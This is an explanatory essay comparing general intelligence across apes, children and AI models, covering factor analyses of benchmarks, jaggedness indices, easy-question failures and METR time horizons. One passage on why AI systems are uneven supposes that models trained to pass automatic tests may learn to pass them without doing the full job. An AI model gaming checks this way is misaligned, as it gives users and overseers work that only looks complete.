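In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues published the best-known comparison of human and ape abilities. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the larger amount, dealt with space, quantities and causes. The social tasks included learning a solution by watching someone else, following a person's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

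On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees were right on about 68 percent of trials, and orangutans on about 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74 percent, while both ape species scored between 33 and 36 percent. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* cites similar results for bonobos.

Children matched chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high on the social ones, so any reasonable weighting of these averages would rank the children first. But the difference between the two gaps is hard to explain with a single scale. If children just had more general ability than chimpanzees, they should have led on both kinds of task, unless the physical tasks were insensitive to the difference. The experimenters were human, though, which may have made the social tasks easier for children than for apes.

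Herrmann and colleagues took the results as support for the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, which holds that people evolved special social skills that let children learn from their group at an early age. Children use those skills to acquire language, techniques and knowledge that no individual could work out alone. A toddler may be no better than a chimpanzee at reasoning about objects and still grow into an adult who can do far more with them. So in the claim that people control apes because they are smarter, "smarter" covers both individual ability and what people have learned from one another.

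Burkart and colleagues extend the idea to other animals and use it to explain how general intelligence could evolve. Large brains consume a lot of energy and slow down development, and an ability to learn helps only if the animal learns something useful. A young ape that watches competent adults is more likely to pick up useful skills than one that explores on its own. Social learning thus increases the benefit of extra brain tissue, so natural selection can favour larger brains in species that learn from one another.

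Andrew Whiten, who helped to develop this broader version, saw a difficulty with it in his commentary on the review. Learning from others can make individual intelligence less necessary. Wild chimpanzees crack nuts with stones only in far West Africa, although suitable materials exist elsewhere, which suggests that very few chimpanzees could invent the technique. Others can learn it by watching. Once a group has the skill, its members face less pressure to be clever enough to discover it. Whiten also asked researchers to keep the broad hypothesis separate from the version about what makes people unique, since evidence for one may not support the other.

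### General ability alongside specialised skills

Burkart and colleagues argue that animals, including people, have both general ability and modular abilities. Their mixed model has two kinds of module. *Primary modules* are largely built in by evolution, such as a young cat's tendency to pounce on small moving objects. *Secondary modules* are skills that an animal learns through general ability and practises until they become automatic. For example, chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. By adulthood the two kinds can look the same, because both are fast and effortless.

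If one group of apes is better with tools and another is better at finding its way, the groups may have inherited different specialised abilities, or they may have used the same general ability to learn different things. To tell these apart, Burkart and colleagues suggest raising young animals with foster parents from another species or population. If the young acquire their foster group's skills, those skills cannot be innate.

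The mixed model is consistent with both sets of primate results. Across a wide range of species, from lemurs to great apes, differences in general ability should be large enough to mostly determine the scores. Among species with similar general ability, specialised habits should matter more. For example, chimpanzees and orangutans spend more effort extracting hidden food than bonobos and gorillas do, which could help them on some tasks and not others. But a model with both factors can fit almost any pattern of scores unless researchers also predict how much each factor will contribute.

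Woodley of Menie and colleagues proposed another way to reconcile the evidence, based on the scores of children and chimpanzees. Tasks that nearly every child passes cannot reveal much about general ability, so the team removed the tasks one by one, starting with those on which children varied least. As they did so, the size of the children's lead on a task correlated more strongly with how much the task reflected g, as expected if the difference between the species is general. The correlation came close to 1 when only three tasks were left. But with three tasks, a correlation above 0.9 would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the two measures were unrelated.

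Measures that were not used to calculate G provide better support for a real general ability. Burkart and colleagues compared Deaner's general factor with a separate measure of self-control, the ability to hold back an obvious but wrong response. Across 11 kinds of primate, self-control and G shared about 66 percent of their variance after correcting for common ancestry. Brain size also correlates with G, although Lefebvre notes that it accounts for only 13 to 18 percent of the variance in the field measures of cognition after accounting for common ancestry.

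Many of the 28 commentaries on the review question what such correlations mean. Shuker and colleagues regard G as a statistical abstraction that could arise even if every ability were completely separate. Primates that eat mainly leaves tend to live in smaller groups, travel over smaller areas and use fewer tools than primates with varied diets. A species with a varied diet may therefore need better social skills, navigation and tool use all at once. Evolution could improve each ability separately, and the scores would still rise together.

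Franck Ramus argued that shared biology would have the same effect. Most genes active in the brain influence several functions. When two populations evolve apart, a change in one of those genes is likely to alter several abilities together, so abilities should correlate somewhat across species even if there is no general ability for evolution to act on. Arden and Zietsch added that G and g may have unrelated causes. For instance, harmful mutations could make some individuals within a species worse at everything, while differences between species could come from brain size.

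Species can be ranked perfectly even if no general ability underlies their performance. Suppose one species can remember locations, a second can do that and count, and a third can do both and also use tools. Each species can do everything the previous one can and more, yet the three abilities could be entirely separate. Burkart and colleagues call this cumulative modularity. They consider it an unlikely explanation of the primate data because it would not predict the links with self-control and brain size. In their reply to the commentaries, they also argue that the origin of the correlations matters less if a general factor predicts how animals cope with new problems. That argument supports using the factor for prediction, but not for judging what would happen if a single ability changed.

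### Living species are not stages of ascent

In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell's *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology* criticized the common practice of comparing a fish, a rat, a cat and a monkey as if they were successive stages in the evolution of the human mind. The title refers to the ancient idea of a ladder of nature, with simple creatures at the bottom and people near the top. Cats did not descend from rats, or monkeys from cats. Each lineage has been evolving separately since it split from the others, so lining these animals up cannot show the order in which human abilities appeared.

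Researchers can still rank living species by their performance on a set of tests, but this criticism removes a common reason for expecting the ranking to hold on every test. If evolution had climbed a ladder and kept every earlier ability, a species on a higher rung would have all the abilities of the species below it, and more. But separate lineages can lose abilities, and they can gain different ones.

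Species can also evolve similar abilities independently. Lefebvre concludes that high rates of innovation evolved three or four times among primates: in great apes, in capuchins, and in baboons and macaques. The capuchin lineage split from the other two more than 40 million years ago. Crows and ravens, which are much more distantly related to these primates, stand out among birds for innovation and tool use.

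Researchers' choice of tests can also lead them to rank species by a human standard. Robert Sternberg, in his commentary on Burkart's review, objected that researchers tend to test animals for what people regard as intelligence. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, describes similar criticism, along with the criticism that psychologists wrongly assume abilities cluster in animals as they do in people. Sternberg drew his examples from comparisons between human cultures. When researchers asked Kpelle people in West Africa to sort objects, the Kpelle grouped them by use instead of by category, which the researchers took as a sign of lower ability. When asked to sort the objects as a stupid person would, the Kpelle easily grouped them by category.

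Sternberg would instead judge animals by how well they handle the problems of their own lives, such as finding food and avoiding predators. Burkart and colleagues reply that such tests could not distinguish flexible intelligence from a built-in skill. A nutcracker, a bird that buries seeds and retrieves them later, would look very intelligent if tested only on finding those seeds, but we would not learn whether it could remember anything else. Unfamiliar tasks test flexibility better, but researchers have to choose the tasks, and their choice can change which species ranks first.

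## Do the abilities of AI models rise together?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks cover different subjects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

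AI models therefore show a clear positive manifold, but the reason is less certain. Larger and newer models tend to be better at most things, so their scores could rise together even if the underlying abilities were largely unrelated.

### From three factors to one

The first factor analysis of language models found three factors, which Burnell and colleagues labelled language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Their 2023 study analysed 29 models on 34 tasks, as described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning, so a general factor could still underlie the separate ones, as in the dog study by Bognár and colleagues. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, which is unsurprising with more tasks than models.

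In 2024, Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models, which they got by removing near-duplicates from 3,862 models on a public leaderboard. Scores on 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance. They tried to group the tests by abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as reasoning and specialist knowledge, but that grouping did not fit the scores. They described the general factor as achievement, not intelligence, because it seemed to reflect what models had learned more than an ability to solve new kinds of problem.

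The *ADELE technical blog* says such results conflict partly because of the choice of tests. A factor analysis can only find abilities that its tests measure, and psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence.

Two analyses from 2026 also found a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models from 2024 to 2026 on 67 sets of creative tasks, grouped into six domains, including humour, storytelling and scientific ideas. The first component accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance across domains. It still accounted for 76.8 percent after the researchers removed the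 part of each score that a separate reasoning test could predict.

Even so, no model led in every creative domain. Kimi K2.5 came first in problem solving but was outside the top five in every other domain. As with the language models Sha and Zhao studied, one number was enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to tell which of the strongest was best at a given task.

### Has the general factor weakened?

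In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and then weakened as developers began to specialise. The paper collects scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58 percent of the scores are missing, so the main analyses use far fewer models. One covers 22 models on four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

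Krakauer divided these models by release date and analyzed each period separately. He also shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times to see how large a component could arise by chance. The last column gives the share that only 5 percent of these shuffles exceeded.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component | Upper limit for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
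| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | too few models |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | too few models |

The fall to 64 percent is based on only four models. With so few models, four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of about 60 percent on average, so the figure is almost no evidence of whether the general factor persisted.

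The last period included the first reasoning models, such as o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which work through long chains of steps before they answer. A second component accounted for roughly another 35 percent of the variance in that period. Krakauer interprets it as a difference between models that search at length for a solution and models that rely on what they learned in training. This is a plausible effect of the new training methods, but he acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. In the seven analyses that had enough models for a test, the second component was never larger than chance could explain.

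The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 percent, is based on somewhat more data. With GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) added as a fifth benchmark, the fall was from 92 to 77 percent. Krakauer attributes this to real differences in how developers built their models, since models released within six months of each other differ little in age. But each period contained only seven or eight models, too few to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.90 from one of 0.73 for any one pair of benchmarks. Models were also approaching the maximum score on some benchmarks. When every model scores above 90 percent, much of the remaining difference is noise, which lowers correlations even if the abilities are as closely linked as before.

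When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component always explained more than 90 percent of the variance on the four benchmarks. Its share peaked at 95.5 percent in early 2024 and ended at 93.3 percent. Pooling makes the general factor look stronger because later models were better than early ones at everything.

To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model's score was above or below the line. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share dropped from 90 to 77 percent, and the adjusted scores still correlated at 0.71 on average. Models that scored high for their time on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

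Release date alone could produce a large general factor. It accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in each of these five benchmarks. If it accounted for 60 percent in each and the scores had nothing else in common, every pair would correlate at 0.6 and the first component would account for 68 percent of the total variance.

Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between abilities by subtracting the first component and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of -0.24, and he concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the subtraction creates negative correlations. When all benchmarks contribute about equally to the component, what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that scores above expectation on one benchmark must score below it on another. With five benchmarks, this gives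 an average correlation of -0.25 if the leftover variances are equal, so Krakauer's average is not evidence of a trade-off.

The leftover correlations were positive between MATH and GPQA Diamond and between GSM8K and HumanEval, which might reflect one group of abilities for difficult reasoning and another for carrying out routine steps. But the leftover correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was unstable, falling from 0.92 to 0.13 in separate analyses of the two middle periods.

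### Model size and the order of learning

Model size is another possible reason why scores rise together. Developers usually measure it by the number of parameters, the values a model learns during training. People have no comparable design feature that varies so widely and predicts so much of their performance.

Kearns analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes counting objects, logical deduction and detecting sarcasm. Scores on pairs of tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the tasks' shared variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

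Model size explains only some of the positive manifold. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of the same size, those that do better on one task still tend to do better on others.

Kearns also argues that the dominant factor disappears in a statistical model that lets size influence abilities directly. The three largest factors in that model account for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. But Kearns also replaced the usual straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. The shares were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 percent, when the model included the curve but not size. So the dominant factor seems to have disappeared because of the curve rather than the adjustment for size. Larger AI models also tended to score higher on all three new factors, so something general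 may still connect them.

Size and a common capacity can also be compatible explanations. If larger models do better because they have more of some general capacity, then controlling for size also removes part of its effect. The same applies to release date, since newer models may have more of that capacity.

Size could also make scores rise together without any common capacity. In Kearns's results, simple counting and parsing improve first as models grow. Tasks such as recognising sarcasm improve at larger sizes, and tasks that require keeping track of many steps improve mainly in the largest models. If separate abilities always appeared in the same order, they would produce a ranking of models, like the cumulative modularity that Burkart and colleagues described for species.

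Other influences are harder to remove. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so subjects the text covers well will be easy for all of them. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. Developers also work to improve their models' scores on popular benchmarks, whereas animals don't prepare in advance for psychologists' tests.

The choice of models also affects how closely benchmarks agree. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models from a wide range of years tend to agree, because models released far apart rank in a similar order on almost any test. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024. An ideal analysis would compare many models of similar size and age. Of these two factors, Krakauer adjusted only for age and Kearns only for size.

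The choice of benchmarks can also change the result. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, to the five benchmarks above, the first component's share fell to 62 percent. The correlation between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval scores was only 0.04. But only nine models had results on all six benchmarks, so part of the drop may come from using a different set of models.

### One index for many benchmarks

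The best-known attempt to summarise a model's scores in a single number is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to 41 benchmarks. It places models and benchmarks on the same numerical scale. In a simple version of this kind of model, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(-a(C - D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model two units above it should score 88 percent.

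Few models have results on every benchmark, so Epoch AI uses models with results on several to work out the benchmarks' relative difficulty. This links old, easy benchmarks to new, hard ones, so Epoch AI can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI cautions that the index overestimates some models because developers can optimise for particular benchmarks. The set of benchmarks also changes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 additions to its collection in July, seven of which feed into the index.

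The formula assumes a single scale. Each model has only one value of C, and a model with a higher value has a higher expected score on every benchmark. If the weaker model wins on some benchmark, that result counts as error. Evidence that capability lies on one scale therefore has to come from how well the formula predicts the actual scores and whether the errors follow a pattern, not from the existence of the index.

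Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined both. The predictions matched the scores well, but the first component of the raw data accounted for only about half of the variance. With dozens of benchmarks, that corresponds to an average correlation between them of slightly under 0.5. The analysis used only benchmarks created since 2023 and estimated many missing scores, so its figure is not directly comparable with Krakauer's 90 percent. It does show that the first component can leave much of the variance unexplained when the benchmarks are recent and varied.

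Most of what remained looked like noise, apart from a second component of borderline significance. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, in which a model carries out a series of actions. They were weaker at interpreting video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models all belonged to Anthropic's Claude family and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, which is how the component got its name, "Claudiness".

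Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Shuker and colleagues made a similar argument about primates with varied diets.

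Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for the contingent world, although such training might still improve other abilities.

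A better test would measure an ability that developers have not trained for and check whether it follows the general factor, but outsiders do not know what the training data contain. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test by giving ten models picture puzzles that involve choosing the image that completes a pattern. Scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though with ten models the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about -0.57 to 0.68. When they combined the puzzles with their tests of spatial memory and mental flexibility, the overall score correlated at 0.86 with the benchmark average.

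Researchers could learn more from experiments like those proposed for pigeons than from further correlations. A developer can train a model on one ability and measure whether others improve or, as Kearns suggests, alter the internal circuits linked to one capability and see which scores change.

### Comparing models with animals and people

The first component accounts for 75 to 90 percent of the variance among AI models, compared with 20 to 45 percent among animals of one species. Much of this gap could come from how researchers measured it. As in the animal studies, the share depends on the number of tests. Some papers also report a share of all variance, while others report a share of only the variance that the tests have in common, which is what Kearns's 72 percent measures. The average correlation between tests avoids both problems. The table gives published averages where they exist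 and otherwise averages calculated from the published results.

| Test-takers | Tests | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Animals of one species (Poirier and colleagues) | varied | 0.185 |
| People taking full intelligence tests | 11–17 | 0.34–0.47 |
| 62 primate species, field reports | 5 | 0.56 |
| 4,395 models (Kearns) | 19 | 0.64 |
| The same models, adjusted for size | 19 | 0.48 |
| 19 models, adjusted for release date (Krakauer) | 5 | 0.71 |
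| 156 models (Haznitrama and colleagues) | 10 | about 0.75 |
| 83 models, six creative domains (Beaty and colleagues) | 6 | 0.78 |
| 80 models, single creative tasks (Beaty and colleagues) | 5 | 0.26 |
| 201 people, the same creative tasks | 5 | 0.13 |

Even these averages are not directly comparable, because a benchmark may contain hundreds of questions, while an animal often gets only a few trials. If animal tests have a repeatability of 0.28, the top of the range that Cauchoix and colleagues found, then an observed correlation of 0.185 implies a true correlation of about 0.66. That is close to the figures for models, so noise alone could explain most of the difference.

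The groups also differ in how varied they are. Comparing small early models with the largest recent ones is more like comparing lemurs with great apes than comparing one mouse with another. The closest animal counterpart is therefore G, the general factor between species, and the average correlation in the field reports on 62 primate species was not far below those for models. But a model's position on such a factor depends partly on the size and training its developer chose, so the resemblance does not mean that the two factors have similar causes.

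The fairest comparison with people comes from Beaty and colleagues, who gave models and people the same five creative tasks, such as finding new uses for a brick or completing a metaphor. Software scored all the answers for novelty and diversity. Performance was more consistent across tasks among models than among people. Alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.64 for models and 0.42 for people, equivalent to average correlations between tasks of about 0.26 and 0.13.

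The correlation of 0.26 is far below the 0.78 that largely the same models showed across the six creative domains. One reason is that each domain score averages about 11 sets of tasks, which cancels out much of what is peculiar to any one set. If every pair of individual sets correlated at 0.26, averages of 11 sets would correlate at about 0.80. The scoring methods also differed, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the calculation shows that a general factor can account for most of the variation in broad averages and yet be a poor guide to a model's performance on a single task.

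## How uneven are AI systems compared with people?

A correlation across AI models compares them only with one another. Suppose three models score 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics, and -3, -2 and -1 in reading pictures. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and one factor accounts for all the variance. Yet relative to people, every model is four standard deviations better at mathematics than at reading pictures. If all three improved by four standard deviations at reading pictures, that gap would vanish but the correlation would stay the same, because it depends only on how far each model is from the models' average.

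*Unevenness*, often called jaggedness, is how far a system's strengths and weaknesses depart from the human pattern. Prunty and colleagues estimated eight abilities for a set of AI systems. Like the three models in the example, the systems differed in overall level but had profiles of much the same shape. Factual knowledge, language and social cognition were among their strongest abilities. Planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, were among the weakest. If all models share a weakness equally, it lowers all their scores together, so a factor analysis of those scores can't detect it.

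### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separate how capable an agent is from how general it is. They sort tasks by difficulty and plot the share that the agent solves at each level. Capability is the area under this curve. For a fully general agent, which solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it, the curve is a single step. They measure the departure from such a step with a quantity called spread:

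spread = √(2M - C²),

where C is capability and M is the area under the curve after multiplying each point by its difficulty. Generality is 1 divided by the spread.

Suppose three agents attempt tasks whose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, another solves half the tasks at every level, and the third solves only the tasks above 5. All three have a capability of 5, but their spreads are 0, 5 and 7.1. They would get the same score on a test with equal numbers of tasks at each level, but on a test with only the easier half, they would score 100, 50 and 0 percent. This is why Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that an average score cannot predict how a system will do when the mix of tasks changes.

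Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that a more capable system is not always more general. They compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles about sequences of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well overall but were less general than most people. They solved some hard sequences that fitted their rule but failed easy ones that did not. On another benchmark, however, simple programs that learned by trial and error had about the same capability as people and higher generality.

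A group can also lack a general factor while some of its members are very general. In the maze study, no factor explained more than 12.3 percent of the variance, yet some participants were close to fully general.

Generality depends on how researchers define difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify flowers, the most general program under one measure of difficulty was not the most general under another. A model that proves theorems but miscounts coffee mugs is very uneven by human standards of difficulty. But the roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that perception takes far more computation than high-level reasoning. If difficulty meant the computation required, a system better at theorems than at pictures would look much less strange.

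### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure unevenness against a human baseline. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, z, is how many human standard deviations the model is above or below the average person. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's z values across all N tasks:

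J = √(Σ(z - average z)² / N).

The index measures how much the gap between a model and people varies across tasks, not how capable the model is overall. A model that is equally far above people on every task therefore has an index of 0, as does one that is equally far below them.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-problem mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples.

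| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | 0 | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = -1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z values. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved much more in visual reasoning than in mathematics.

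Morris and colleagues meant the example only to explain the method, and newer models have since replaced both models in it. It is also weak evidence of a trend because almost any large improvement would have made the next model look more even. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the maximum in mathematics, so its successor could gain at most 0.51 there, compared with 2.59 in visual reasoning. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47.

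The baselines also differ, since the mathematics scores are relative to experts and the visual scores are relative to people in general. Both models would be further ahead in mathematics and have a higher index if they were compared with ordinary adults.

People are uneven too, which is why Morris and colleagues compare models with the average of many people. By a rough calculation, if people's scores on the two tests correlated at 0.4 and followed a normal distribution, about one person in 170 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about one in ten at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro. With only two tests, even a system whose mix of abilities is very unlike a human's could get scores that a slightly unusual person might get.

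### Strong at theorems, unreliable with pictures

The clearest recent evidence of unevenness comes from questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, some in text and some with pictures. For example, models had to count the mugs without steam in the foreground of a picture, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, each made up of an original and three close variations.

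*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models could solve the exam's problems but did not do so every time. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, and 100 percent when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and variations, their average was 85.8 percent. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent.

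Small error rates add up quickly under such a rule. If a model had an independent 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly, it would get four in a row right 89 percent of the time and 16 in a row only 61 percent of the time. People also make careless mistakes and would probably score a little below 100 percent under the same rule, so that score is the fair comparison for the 85.8 percent.

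Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that models were likely to fail. They tested five models four times each on every original question and kept the question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. The exam therefore shows that leading models still fail at some very easy tasks, but not how often they fail at easy tasks in general.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. That share may partly reflect how many questions involved pictures, but two other benchmarks point to the same weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions designed to be easy for people. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at visual reasoning tasks. In 53 percent of the failures, the model misperceived something visible, and in 41 percent it failed to infer something the picture only implied.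 Faulty logic accounted for only 5 percent.

Kelly and colleagues contrast these mistakes with what AI has achieved in mathematics and programming. They cite computer-checked progress that AI helped make on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Almost anyone can count mugs, but very few people could contribute to either kind of work.

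### How long a task can AI finish?

Another way to compare abilities is by how long a task takes people. The research organisation METR calculates a model's *time horizon* on this basis. A model with a one-hour horizon is predicted to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert an hour. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, mathematics and scientific questions. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a 100-minute horizon in software would have a horizon of one to two and a half minutes in computer use.

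Horizons in software have since grown a great deal, according to the November 2026 update of METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish software tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. People still do better on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

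The gap is even wider in physical work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports figures from the 2026 AI Index showing that robots complete only 12 percent of real household tasks. That number reflects the limits of motors and grippers as well as of AI models.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, always solved about a third of the tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. A 40-fold difference in time horizon therefore does not always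 correspond to the same difference in ability.

Performance also varies within a single profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its own researchers use AI agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on models in training but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for the systems that run finished models. These figures are a poor measure of how uneven AI systems are compared with people, because people would probably find the programming harder too.

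### Why are AI systems uneven?

The most popular explanation for this unevenness is that AI gets good at whatever developers can check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. This works well when a computer can tell success from failure, such as by running a program or comparing an answer with the known solution. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites Wei's proposed rule (2025) that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, contrasts mathematics and coding with business strategy, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was right.

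If training rewards passing automatic tests, models may learn to pass them without doing everything a good programmer would. METR's finding that models lag on judgement fits this explanation. So does its earlier finding that agents did substantially worse when people graded their work as a whole than when a program checked it.

Visual perception is a problem for this explanation. The number of mugs without steam is as easy to check as the answer to a sum, and developers could generate millions of similar pictures with known answers. Either they have not trained models much on such tasks or the training has not worked well enough. In both cases, a task that is easy to check is easier to train on, but models may still not become good at it.

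A second explanation is the training data. Language models learn mainly from text and, as one would expect, the profiles that Prunty and colleagues estimated show strong factual knowledge and language but weak object permanence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Children also spend those years looking at objects and handling them.

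Toner adds that some information needed for a job is hard to give to a model. Someone can paste in a codebase as text, but her colleague who manages grants at a university has to know which official instructions are out of date and whom to ask for an exception. A model without that knowledge could fail at the job even if it reasoned perfectly, so some of the unevenness users see comes from what models are told rather than what they can do.

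The third candidate is architecture, the way a model is built. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. This suggests that models often misread the picture before they start reasoning, which more reasoning would not fix. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* found that when at least five models failed a task, typically 80 percent of them failed for the same reason. Shared designs could explain this, but so could similar training data. The task also limits which mistakes are possible, since a question about which way someone is facing will mostly produce errors about direction.

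None of this evidence separates the causes cleanly, because developers change data, training and design together. Morris and colleagues suggest calculating the jaggedness index at successive stages of a model's training. A jump during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks would suggest that rewards cause the unevenness. If the model were already equally uneven before that stage, its data or design would be a better explanation.

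### Is the unevenness shrinking?

When people disagree about how uneven AI systems are, some may mean whether a model is behind people on any ability, and others how much its abilities differ from one another. Suppose a model's z values on three abilities are 4, 1 and -2, and each rises by 3, to 7, 4 and 1. The model was behind people on one ability and is now ahead on all three. But the differences between its abilities have not changed, so the jaggedness index is still 2.45.

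Morris and colleagues recommend capping extreme z values, for example at 3, so that one superhuman ability does not dominate the index. That cap lowers the index in this example from 2.05 to 0.94, although the model's profile is unchanged. As models pass people on more tasks, a capped index will tend towards 0 however the underlying differences change.

There is good evidence that models are catching up with people in particular areas where models have been weak. SimpleBench has more than 200 trick questions about everyday situations, on which nine people averaged 83.7 percent. Its website used to state that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable with 81.9 percent, but the SimpleBench team has since crossed that out. The lead was less than two points and the human sample was very small, so exactly when models overtook people means little, but people no longer have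 a clear advantage.

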